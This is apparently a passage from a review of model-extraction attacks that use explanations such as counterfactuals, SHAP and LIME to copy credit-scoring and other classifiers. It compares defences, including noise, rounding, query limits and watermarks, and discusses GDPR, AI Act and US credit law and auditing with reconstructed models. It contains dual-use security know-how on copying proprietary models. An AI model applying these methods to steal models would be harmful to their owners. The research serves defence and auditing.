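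AUTOLYCUS worked well on simple models. It copied a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data with 99.2% fidelity after 100 queries, and one trained on census income data with 99.8% fidelity after 1,000. For a decision tree trained on the census data, it reached 93.7% fidelity with 1,000 queries. The PathFinding attack needed 18,323 queries but produced an exact copy, so the query counts aren't directly comparable.

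The attack failed on images, where a single pixel carries little information about the decision. With LIME, it had difficulty finding all the branches of the census decision tree. On a neural network that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms, additional queries with LIME explanations brought little improvement. On the census logistic regression, fidelity never exceeded 77% when the attack changed only the top-ranked feature, compared with 95% when it changed five.

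These results show that the whole attack works, but not how much the explanations contribute. The paper's simplest baseline was a surrogate trained on the starting examples, without any queries. The other comparisons were with different attacks, whose results came from earlier papers.

### Separating the explanation from the attack

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the AUTOLYCUS attack mattered by changing one part at a time while keeping the starting examples and query budget the same. They used six tabular datasets and five types of model, including logistic regression and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained ten target models on different splits of the data.

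On average, ranking features with SHAP or LIME helped the attack no more than choosing them at random. Average fidelity was 0.2 percentage points higher with random choice than with SHAP's ranking, and 0.6 points higher than with LIME's. Both differences are small enough to be noise. The rankings raised fidelity for some targets, by as much as 9.8 points, but lowered it by even more for others.

LIME's bin edges were more useful. Moving features just past these edges, rather than one unit from their current values, raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average. On a dataset about choosing crops for different soils and climates, the gain was 15 to 41 points.

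But the bin edges contain no information about the model. By default, LIME places them at the quartiles of a background dataset, the values that divide the data into four equal parts, so an attacker with similar data can calculate nearly the same edges. Magara and colleagues compared LIME's edges with the attacker's own in the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped. The attacker's edges did better by 0.7 points on average. On the crop data, one example per class was often enough to calculate the edges.

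When the attacker's data covered only about a third of the classes, fidelity was 5.4 points higher with the service's edges than with the attacker's own. The attacker's own edges still added about 20 points compared with using none.

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, Cutpurse, that requests no explanations. It calculates its own bin edges, chooses features at random, creates inputs that differ from those it already has, and runs eight-step binary searches between inputs with different decisions. The table gives average fidelity, calculated from their results for each combination. The crop, handwritten digit, breast cancer and census datasets contain continuous features, while the nursery and mushroom datasets have only categorical features.

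| Attack | Datasets with continuous features | Categorical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 64% | 79% |
| Service's ranking, no bin edges | 63% | 82% |
| AUTOLYCUS: service's ranking and bin edges | 73% | 84% |
| Random features, attacker's own bin edges | 74% | 83% |
| Cutpurse | 80% | 81% |

On data with continuous features, Cutpurse beat AUTOLYCUS by about seven points without using any explanations. In a separate breakdown, the binary searches and the more varied inputs contributed about equally on average. The binary searches helped most with random forests and logistic regression, while the varied inputs helped most with naive Bayes, a simple model that estimates how common each feature value is in each class.

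Cutpurse did worse than AUTOLYCUS on categorical data, where bin edges mean little because the order of the categories is arbitrary. When the attacker had no bin edges, the ranking raised average fidelity on such data by nearly four points, which suggests that it can help. But that average covers only two datasets, so it is weak evidence that the ranking leaks information.

Cutpurse also needs a reasonable query budget. With 100 queries, it could perform worse than AUTOLYCUS because its binary searches and varied inputs used more than half of the budget. With 250 queries, it performed better than AUTOLYCUS in the examples Magara and colleagues describe.

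The study assumes the attacker has some realistic data, knows the type of model and receives probabilities along with decisions. It doesn't test counterfactuals, and its main finding shouldn't be extended to them. LIME's default bin edges would be the same for any model explained with the same background data, but a counterfactual depends on where the target model's decision boundary lies, so the attacker can't calculate it from data alone.

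### Explanations that attackers compute themselves

An attacker can often compute an explanation even when the service returns none. Milli and colleagues show how to do this for gradients by changing each feature slightly, one at a time, and recording how much the output changes. Reconstructing a network with 784 inputs this way takes about 784 times as many queries as it would if the service returned gradients. The method requires precise scores rather than just decisions, because a small change to the input rarely changes the decision.

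LIME only requires running the model on altered inputs, so an attacker can use it too, though each explanation takes many queries. The attacker can instead train a rough surrogate and compute explanations from that, which takes no further queries but repeats the surrogate's errors. The review by Oksuz and colleagues describes XaMEA, an attack on image classifiers that kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to derive the explanations.

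The number of label queries needed to imitate a counterfactual generator depends on the model. The attacker on the 20-feature linear model can calculate an approximate counterfactual for any input after about 200 label queries. For a neural network, binary search between two inputs finds a boundary point, but not necessarily the closest one. For the random forests described earlier, imitating the generator would take hundreds of times as many label queries as counterfactual queries.

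An explanation computed from the model's outputs contains no information beyond those outputs. It can still improve an attack by helping the attacker choose better queries or train the surrogate more effectively.

### Distilling language models with counterfactuals

The same property that makes counterfactuals useful to an attacker can help a developer with distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs with Counterfactual Explanations*, applied this to language models for specific tasks, such as classifying text. They paired each training example with a slightly altered version that changes the teacher's answer.

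They tested the method with between 8 and 512 training examples. Half of each student's examples were original and half were counterfactuals. These students still performed better than students trained in the usual way on the same total number of examples, all of them original. Because the totals were equal, the comparison measures how much a counterfactual helps the student compared with another ordinary example.

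Distillation differs from an attack mainly in who controls the teacher. A developer who distils their own model can query it freely, see its probabilities and check every counterfactual. An attacker has to obtain counterfactuals from the service or pay for the queries needed to find them. In distillation, the student only has to do its task well, so a developer may be happy for its predictions to differ from the teacher's where the teacher is wrong.

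## Defences and what they cost

A service that gives counterfactuals can add random noise, return less precise answers, watch for suspicious queries or mark its answers so that the owner can later recognise a copy of the model. Most of these defences stop only some attacks, and several make the explanation worse for the person who receives it.

### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if

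Pr[A(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) is in S]

for every such pair and every set S of possible results. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%. With ε = 5, the probability can change by a factor of 148.

The usual way to train a model privately is to cap each record's influence on each weight update, then add random noise to the update. The noise multiplier is the size of the noise relative to the cap. The value of ε depends on this multiplier, the number of updates and the share of records that each update uses.

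A model's privacy guarantee also covers anything computed from the model without going back to the training data, including counterfactuals generated that way.

Differential privacy protects the training records but doesn't hide the model, and Oksuz and colleagues stress that an attacker can still copy a differentially private model. Suppose a lender's boundary would be 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 without noise, and noise in training changes it to 2.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ = 3.2. Under straight-line distance, one exact counterfactual gives the attacker the second boundary, which is the one the lender uses, as easily as it would have given the first.

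Differential privacy is better suited to stopping attacks that try to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. *Explanations Leak* (2026) combines it with active learning, in which a model learns from selected examples, to defend against these attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactuals raised one attack's accuracy on brain-activity data from 58% to 77%, and that differential privacy reduced the leak with some loss of usefulness. Any protection against copying the model is a side effect, and only experiments can show how large it is.

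### Noise in the counterfactual generator

Owners can add noise to the counterfactual generator and leave the target model unchanged. In *Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022) train an autoencoder with noise in its loss function. They use it to compute a noisy average of the training records in each class, then search for a counterfactual that is near both the input and the average of the desired class. The noise is inversely proportional to the privacy budget ε, so there is 30 times as much noise at ε = 0.025 as at ε = 0.75.

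On census income data, 96.8% of the private counterfactuals changed the decision at ε = 0.75 and 91.8% at ε = 0.025, compared with 97.2% for DiCE. The private counterfactuals also tended to require larger changes to the input than DiCE's. Yang and colleagues report that their method reduces the risk of model extraction, but their formal guarantee doesn't cover extraction. It compares two training datasets while keeping the target model the same, so it doesn't limit what the counterfactuals reveal about that model.

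Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether a different private generator protects against copying. The generator has two neural networks. One proposes changes to an input, and the other tries to tell the altered inputs from real records. The researchers added noise with a multiplier of 3 when training the first network. They don't report ε, and it is unclear whether the generator has a valid privacy guarantee, because the second network also learns from real records and they don't mention adding noise when training it.

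The attacker knew nothing about the training data and sent between 50 and 1,000 random inputs. The table gives the range of fidelity across these query counts for surrogates trained in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | No counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals | Ordinary counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–76% | 60–81% | 80–85% |
| Credit card fraud | 58–75% | 52–79% | 83–90% |
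| California Housing | 57–74% | 57–67% | about 10 points above no counterfactuals |

The noise helped most when the attacker had few queries. Ezzeddine and colleagues also tested an attack that used distillation. With 50 to 200 queries on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it reached 83% to 87% fidelity with ordinary counterfactuals but only 60% to 75% with private ones. Much of the protection disappeared with larger query budgets. The best surrogates trained without distillation on that dataset reached 81% fidelity with private counterfactuals, four points less than with ordinary ones.

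On California Housing, training on the private counterfactuals gave the attacker a worse surrogate than using no counterfactuals. A real attacker would ignore them and train on the model's decisions, so the protection there is smaller than the table suggests. The surrogates trained on counterfactuals apparently didn't use the original queries, which the attacker would already have. Using both might have improved these surrogates.

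The fraud results also need caution, because only 492 of the dataset's 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. A surrogate that labelled every transaction legitimate would agree with any accurate target more than 99% of the time. Either the researchers rebalanced the test data, which they don't mention, or all these surrogates did much worse than always guessing "legitimate".

The researchers measured the quality of a counterfactual by how much it raised the target model's probability for the desired class. Adding noise reduced the average rise from 0.70 to 0.45 on the fraud data and from 0.24 to 0.12 on Give Me Some Credit, but increased it slightly on California Housing. A rise of 0.12 reverses a decision only if the probability was already at least 0.38. The private counterfactuals also required smaller changes, which is an advantage only if they still reverse the decision, and the researchers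 don't report how many did. They measured quality on the attacker's random inputs, so the effect on real applicants remains unknown.

### Noise in the model compared with noise in the generator

Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, used the same distillation attack to compare adding noise to the target model, the generator or both. They set the noise multiplier to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They don't report ε here either, but a multiplier as low as 0.1 usually gives a very weak privacy guarantee. The table shows the highest fidelity the attacker reached on California Housing with up to 1,000 queries.

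| Where the noise was | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 80% |
| Generator, level 0.1 | 78% |
| Generator, level 0.5 | 75% |
| Generator, level 0.9 | 72% |
| Model, level 0.1 | 76% |
| Model, level 0.5 | 75% |
| Model, level 0.1, and generator | 70% |
| Model, level 0.5, and generator | 71% |

Adding noise in both places protected the model best, but the attacker still lost only about ten points. Random guessing would score about 50% on this dataset because the two classes are equally common.

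Who is affected depends on the defence. Adding noise to the model makes its decisions worse for everyone, including people who never ask for an explanation. When the task was to predict from brain activity whether a person's eyes were open or closed, noise at level 0.9 reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 85%. Its recall, the share of positive cases it identifies, fell from 90% to 66%.

Adding noise to the generator doesn't change the model's decisions, but it makes the explanations less useful. On California Housing, a noise level of 0.9 cut the average rise in the desired class's probability from 0.49 to 0.06, so following the advice would rarely change the decision. The attacker's best fidelity fell by only eight points, to 72%. That is close to the 74% that Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano measured on the same dataset for an attacker without counterfactuals, so at this noise level the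 owner might as well give no explanation.

Even these modest gains may be overstated. The description of the attacker's training mentions an optimiser that adds noise when differential privacy is in use. If the surrogates were trained with it, the attack was weakened by noise that no real attacker would choose to add.

### Less informative counterfactuals

An owner can also change what the service returns without adding random noise. The table matches the main options with the attacks described earlier.

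| Change | What it hinders | What it leaves largely intact | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate instead of closest counterfactuals | Recovery of a linear model from one answer; proof that a copied tree is exact | Trained surrogates; nearly exact copies of trees | The advice may ask for much more change than necessary |
| Robust counterfactuals | Methods that assume the counterfactual lies on the boundary | DualCF; recovery of linear models when the attacker knows the radius | Larger changes, though the advice still works after a small shortfall |
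| Rounded values | Exact recovery of weights and thresholds | Trained surrogates; attackers who add label queries | Slightly larger changes |
| One counterfactual per query instead of several | Trained surrogates on a small query budget | Exact attacks, which need only one answer per query | No choice between different routes to approval |
| No explanations for favourable decisions | DualCF; proof that a copied tree is exact | Recovery of linear models; clamping; RECAST | Approved applicants don't learn which changes to avoid |

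Some of these changes, such as rounding, give little protection. Suppose a lender approves incomes above £44,310 and rounds its advice up to the next £1,000. A rejected applicant is told to earn £45,000, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule learns that the threshold is between £44,000 and £45,000. Ten label queries narrow this range to about £1. Without them, the attacker can guess £44,500, which gives the wrong decision only for people who earn between £44,310 and £44,500. Rounding to £10,000 would hide more, but it would tell applicants to earn £50,000 when £44,311 is enough.

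Coarser values can still help stop linkage attacks, in which someone matches an explanation to a real person. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* mentions a method that uses them this way, but says the approach doesn't carry over to model extraction.

Aïvodji and colleagues expect a general trade-off, in which more realistic explanations lead to better copies of the model. But the experiments with different generators showed that an owner can make the explanations worse without gaining any protection.

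### Explanations that are true but narrow

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a defence for models made of if-then rules. It explains decisions with rules instead of counterfactuals. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. A 19-year-old who earns less than that could receive the explanation "income below $5,000 and age at most 20". This explanation is true, because the lender does reject everyone who fits it, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also rejects older people with incomes that low.

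The method starts with a rule that led to the rejection and adds other conditions that the applicant meets, chosen so that the complete description fits as few people in the training data as possible. Finding the best combination is hard in general, but choosing one condition at a time usually takes less than 0.1 seconds. If an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the service reuses it, which reveals nothing new. Applicants with favourable decisions receive no explanation.

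Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with up to three added conditions. The attacker made 2,000 queries and trained a decision tree on the answers as a surrogate. The surrogate could also use the explanations directly, rejecting anyone who fitted one of them. On two of the datasets, the surrogates made more errors than when the service returned the original rules. Sometimes the attacker did no better with the narrow explanations than with none. The defence's advantage was less clear on the third dataset.

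For comparison, explanations from LIME were wrong for 3% to 20% of the people the model would have approved. These errors sometimes protected the model slightly better after 1,000 queries, because the attacker couldn't rely on the explanations.

Faithful Defense's explanations are a poor guide to what to change. The 19-year-old might conclude that they will be approved once they turn 21, even though only a higher income would help. A counterfactual has to name a change that works, so an owner can't add irrelevant conditions to it without making the advice more demanding.

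### Watching the queries

A service can limit how many queries each account makes, or look for patterns that ordinary users don't produce. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the client's earlier ones. For natural inputs these distances tend to follow a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when they don't.

Query limits work well against attacks that need enormous numbers of queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account, the label-only attack that used 5 billion queries to recover a small network's weights would need 5 million accounts. Limits are much less effective against attacks that use counterfactuals. One to about 20 counterfactuals can be enough to reconstruct a linear model with 20 features, and the forests trained on the COMPAS data took about 150 queries or fewer.

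Aïvodji and colleagues argue that monitoring will also fail against their attack. A few hundred realistic records sent in one batch look much like ordinary use, and there is no sequence of probing steps to detect. The attacker can also divide the queries among accounts under different names, so 1,000 queries spread over 20 accounts would be only 50 per account.

Oksuz and colleagues accept both objections and conclude that services can't rely on query volume alone. They rate the evidence for query limits and monitoring as partial or indirect. Their AUTOLYCUS experiments suggest that limits slow extraction, but they don't show how often a detector would catch a small batch of realistic queries.

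Some of the other attacks should be easier to notice. DualCF submits each counterfactual as a new query, and a service that stores the counterfactuals it returns could check for this. However, an applicant who follows the advice and applies again does the same thing. The applicant would normally wait months instead of seconds, which could help tell the two apart, but an attacker could submit the second query from another account. Random inputs also stand out, but blocking them would only lead the attacker to use realistic queries, which produce better copies of the model.

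Identity checks make false accounts harder to open, so an attacker can split queries across accounts less easily at a bank than on an anonymous website. The checks don't stop real applicants from pooling their explanations.

### Watermarks

A watermark can help an owner prove that someone trained a model on the service's answers, but it doesn't prevent copying. In *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, Guo and colleagues propose CFMark, which shifts the numerical features of each counterfactual by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves categorical features unchanged.

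To choose the shifts, the owner simulates the theft. The owner trains one surrogate on data that include the marked counterfactuals and another on data without them, then adjusts the shifts to meet three aims:

- The first surrogate should be more confident about the marked counterfactuals than about the unmarked originals.
- The second surrogate should show no such difference.
- The target model should give the marked and unmarked versions similar probabilities, so that the advice still works.

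A real attacker's surrogate acquires the mark in the same way, because training raises the surrogate's confidence on its training examples. To check a suspect model, the owner submits pairs of marked and unmarked counterfactuals and compares the probabilities the model returns. A statistical test then shows whether the average difference exceeds a set margin by more than chance would explain.

Guo and colleagues tested CFMark on 1,800 surrogates, using four datasets, three counterfactual generators and at most 128 queries per attack. Two thirds of the surrogates were trained on marked counterfactuals, either in the ordinary way or with DualCF, and the rest were trained on decisions alone. The average F1 score was 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged models that were trained on marked counterfactuals with the share of all such models that the test flagged.

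CFMark's scores are less impressive than they look, because two thirds of the models were positives and a test that flagged every model would score 0.80. CFMark averaged 0.95 with DiCE and 0.91 with Growing Spheres, a generator that searches at random around the input, but only 0.80 with C-CHVAE. On credit-card default data with C-CHVAE, it scored 0.52.

False accusations matter most if the owner wants to go to court. On the credit-card data with DiCE, a version of CFMark that ignored the second aim, avoiding false accusations, flagged 48 of the 50 innocent surrogates. Giving that aim enough weight reduced this to zero, and the test still flagged every guilty one. But the innocent surrogates were also copies of the target, made from its decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how often CFMark would flag a model that a competitor had trained independently.

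The effect on applicants is small. On average, the share of counterfactuals that changed the decision fell by 1.3%, and the distance from the input grew by 1.6%. The worst case was home-equity credit data with C-CHVAE, where the share fell from 100% to 94%.

The mark survived further training of the surrogate almost perfectly. When the researchers removed about 60% of the surrogate's weights, the test still identified more than 75% of the surrogates as copies, and the removal also made them worse copies. The researchers didn't test clamping, which might weaken the mark because it stops raising the surrogate's confidence once the surrogate accepts a counterfactual.

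CFMark needs the suspect model's probabilities, so a thief could avoid this test by having the copy return only decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that watermarks are also useless against someone who keeps the copy private. An applicant who uses a copy to estimate their chances at home, or a fraudster who uses one to prepare an application, never exposes it to a test.

### Matching the defence to what needs protecting

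Oksuz and colleagues argue that calling explanations "privacy-preserving" means little without saying what the defence protects. That could be the decision function, which belongs to the model's owner, or the training records and the applicant's data, which concern other people. The table follows their assessment of the defences and adds watermarks.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
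|---|---|---|
| Noise in model training | Training records, with a formal guarantee | The decision function; the applicant's data |
| Noise in the counterfactual generator | The decision function, as far as tests show | Whatever an attacker can learn from decisions |
| Faithful Defense | The decision function | Training records; the applicant's data |
| Query limits and monitoring | The decision function, against attacks with many queries | Attacks with few queries or many accounts |
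| Watermarks | The owner's ability to prove copying | Copies that stay private |
| Access controls and deletion of old explanations | The applicant's data | Explanations that applicants share themselves |

The applicant's data need separate protection because a counterfactual repeats most of them. If the advice changes only income, every other value in it is the applicant's own. Private training doesn't protect these values, since the applicant may never have been in the training data. The service has to restrict access to stored explanations and delete them when it no longer needs them.

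A defence that protects training records may do nothing to stop someone copying the model. The review describes DeepLeak, a 2026 study in which clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced leaks about training records by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. That result doesn't show that the same changes would prevent copying. In a separate attack that copied image classifiers, perturbing the explanations changed the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

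Protecting one output can also leave another open to attack. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to hide who was in the training data. Attackers who also used feature-importance explanations could still tell members from non-members, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarly, if a service blurs its counterfactuals but still returns precise probabilities, an attacker can copy the model by training a surrogate on the probabilities instead.

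## What the findings mean for releasing explanations

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that a company can use counterfactuals to explain a decision without disclosing its model's internal logic. They added that counterfactuals are less likely to reveal trade secrets if there are reasonable limits on how many a company has to provide.

A single explanation reveals little about a complex model, but a few hundred can be enough for an attacker to build a copy that reproduces most of a neural network's decisions. The attacker still doesn't learn the network's weights, so its internal logic stays hidden in a literal sense. But a competitor or a fraudster mainly wants to know what the model will decide, and they can use the copy to predict that.

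The claim fails for linear models, because one exact counterfactual can be enough to recover everything that determines their decisions.

Three of Wachter and colleagues' other recommendations conflict with their condition because they would make a model easier to copy. They wanted companies to explain favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones and to offer a varied set of counterfactuals for each. They also suggested "auditing APIs", interfaces through which individuals or independent auditors could request counterfactuals automatically.

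### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

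Wachter and colleagues argued that these provisions required only a general description of the system, and that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union came to a different conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data count the same. The expert also wanted the company to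 provide a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice ruled that the woman has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

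A counterfactual fits that description, but the Court mentioned it only as something a national court could accept. The judgment doesn't require companies to provide counterfactuals, let alone the closest one or exact figures. Article 15 also concerns the person's own data, so a company doesn't have to explain what it would decide about invented people and can meet this duty without opening an interface to arbitrary queries.

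A company can't withhold an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. If the company thinks it would, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

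Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it isn't generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that answered unlimited queries with exact counterfactuals might struggle to show that its decision rule was still a trade secret.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

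Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, contains a separate right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The listed uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

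That person can then ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations don't require a counterfactual either. A bank could name the factors that counted most and say how its staff used the model's output.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems until then. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date stayed the same. The regulation didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed.

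The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender whose model is in service before December 2027 could therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't apply until it redesigns the model. The lender's GDPR duties apply in the meantime.

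### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must name the principal reasons but doesn't have to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" can be enough, without the number of years that would have led to approval, so lenders don't have to provide a counterfactual.

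The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions. The circulars interpret an existing duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so lenders would still have to give these reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

A list of principal reasons probably reveals much less about the model than a counterfactual does. It resembles a ranking of features by importance, and Magara and colleagues found that such rankings barely improved an extraction attack on average. But the list is also less useful to the applicant, who learns that their debts were a problem but not how much they would need to repay.

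### One explanation or an open interface

The risk of releasing explanations depends heavily on who chooses the inputs. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation by letter learns about their own record and can't ask about others. If an interface explains any input, an attacker can use each answer to choose the next query.

Wachter and colleagues mention one intermediate case, a proposal by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale to let consumers enter hypothetical changes to their credit histories and see the effect. Such a tool needn't return counterfactuals, because users can find them by trying different values. An attacker could do the same but would need more queries.

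| Form of access | Inputs | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to one rejected applicant | The applicant's own record | Little about a complex model; possibly all of a linear one |
| Letters that applicants pool | Records of many real people | Enough for a useful copy if a few hundred people take part |
| Online tool that returns only decisions | Invented records | A linear model in a few hundred queries; more complex models with larger budgets |
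| Interface that returns counterfactuals | Invented records, each chosen after seeing earlier answers | Close copies with few queries, sometimes exact ones |

Pooling can work even if few people take part. Suppose a lender refuses 12,000 people a year and sends each a counterfactual. If 1% of them share their counterfactuals and application data, a researcher has 120 counterfactuals. With 100 rejected applicants, 100 approved ones and 100 counterfactuals, Zhao and colleagues copied neural networks with an average fidelity between 70% and 91%. Their samples were random, but volunteers might all come from the same town or campaign group.

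### How a lender might decide

Suppose the lender uses 20 numerical features and wants to help rejected applicants without giving its model to competitors. It could start by explaining only decisions on real applications whose data it has checked against payslips and credit records, so that an attacker can't submit invented applicants. This blocks DualCF and the Tree Reconstruction Attack, which both depend on queries chosen in response to earlier answers. Real applicants could still compare their letters.

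One explanation per decision is a reasonable limit. The GDPR's recitals, which help interpret its articles, refer to access "at reasonable intervals", so the lender shouldn't refuse every later request. It can send the same explanation again as long as the request concerns the same decision, because a repeated explanation gives an attacker no new information.

Even a strict limit on explanations would do little to protect a linear model. If the generator minimises the sum of absolute changes, about 20 explanations can reveal all the weights. An applicant who applied once every three months would need five years to collect them, but 20 applicants could pool theirs in an afternoon. The lender should therefore assume that outsiders can learn the model, and make sure that knowing it doesn't help anyone cheat. For example, knowing the income threshold wouldn't much help a fraudster if the lender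 verifies every applicant's income.

The lender also has to choose which decisions to explain with counterfactuals. Refusals are the obvious choice, because rejected applicants can use the advice. The GDPR right isn't limited to refusals, so an approved applicant may also be entitled to an explanation. Telling this applicant which factors mattered most, but not what change would have led to a refusal, would meet the request without giving outsiders counterfactuals from both sides of the decision boundary. Someone offered a loan on worse terms than they asked for is closer to a rejected applicant, and might benefit from knowing what would have brought a better offer.

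The figures in an explanation only need to be precise enough for the applicant to act on, as in "reduce your card debt by £2,000". The lender should also leave out the model's probability, which the applicant doesn't need.

A counterfactual needn't disclose anyone else's data, as Wachter and colleagues point out, and with most generators it doesn't. But a generator that returns the nearest approved record gives the applicant another customer's details, so the lender should avoid it even if its suggestions are realistic.

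Finally, the lender has to decide how long its advice remains valid. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could promise the better outcome to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. This would make the explanation much more valuable to the applicant. It would also discourage the lender from adding random noise to its answers, because the lender would have to honour advice that fell short of the model's real requirements.

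Retraining the model often would make an attacker's copy outdated, but it would also outdate the advice given to applicants. The lender could protect applicants by promising to apply the old terms to them. It must also be able to explain a decision after replacing the model, so it can either archive the old model or compute and store the counterfactual when it makes the decision. Storing counterfactuals is safer because an attacker can't use them to get answers to new queries, but the lender then has to protect the personal data they contain.

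With these choices, a competitor could no longer copy a neural network or tree ensemble by sending queries from a computer. A group of applicants could still build an approximate copy. The lender could prevent this only by making the explanations less informative for everyone, and it might decide to accept the remaining risk.

Limiting queries is harder for a company that sells credit scores to other lenders. Its customers submit thousands of real applications, so a limit low enough to stop copying would also stop legitimate use. The company could offer counterfactuals only for applications that a lender has refused. It could also use its contracts to forbid customers from training models on the answers, which wouldn't prevent copying but would give it grounds to sue.

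### What auditors and applicants can do with a copy

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the people a model is used to assess. A lender may be using a model that discriminates, and outsiders may have no direct way to test it.

Individual counterfactuals can reveal discrimination. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment with law students, the counterfactuals for two of the five students changed the student's race to white and raised the exam score, so the model's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess an algorithm for racial bias. Five students are too few to measure the effect across a population, and a generator that holds race fixed would hide the effect.

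An auditor with a reconstructed model can run thousands of records through it, compare approval rates between groups, or change only one feature and count how many decisions change. This doesn't require the owner's cooperation or further queries to the original model.

The surrogate's mistakes can distort the result, however. Suppose a lender approves half of the applicants in each of two groups, and a surrogate has 90% fidelity in both. If all its mistakes are wrongful approvals in one group and wrongful refusals in the other, it will approve 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. The auditor would see a 20-percentage-point gap that doesn't exist. Such mistakes could also hide a real gap of that size.

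A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still be wrong about many members of a small group. If a minority makes up 10% of the reference set, a surrogate could be wrong about half of its members and still have 95% fidelity. An auditor should therefore measure fidelity separately for each group and check whether the mistakes are more often approvals or refusals.

Zhao and colleagues designed RECAST partly for auditing and added a way to measure differences between groups. This fairness diagnostic turns an applicant's distances from RECAST's two prototypes into a score:

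p(x) = σ(distance from x to the rejected prototype − distance from x to the approved prototype)

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means the applicant is nearer to the approved prototype. The diagnostic then compares two groups, such as men and women, by calculating how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's.

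This diagnostic can detect a difference that approval rates do not show. Suppose three people in one group score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and three in another score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, both groups have two approvals, but raising it to 0.55 leaves the first group with only one. The diagnostic gives 0.1 whatever the threshold, because the second group's scores are 0.1 higher throughout.

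A second version compares only people with the same actual outcome, such as those who repaid their loans. It tests whether the model treats equally reliable borrowers alike. Public research datasets include the outcomes, but an auditor would often lack them, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Zhao and colleagues calculated both measures for the target model and each surrogate, then took the difference. They repeated this as they added more noise to the test data. RECAST's results stayed closer to the target's than those of surrogates trained in the ordinary way or with clamping, and worsened more slowly as the noise increased. This suggests RECAST would give an auditor a more accurate picture of group differences than the two older methods. Zhao and colleagues say the diagnostics are only for auditing and don't claim RECAST makes a model fairer.

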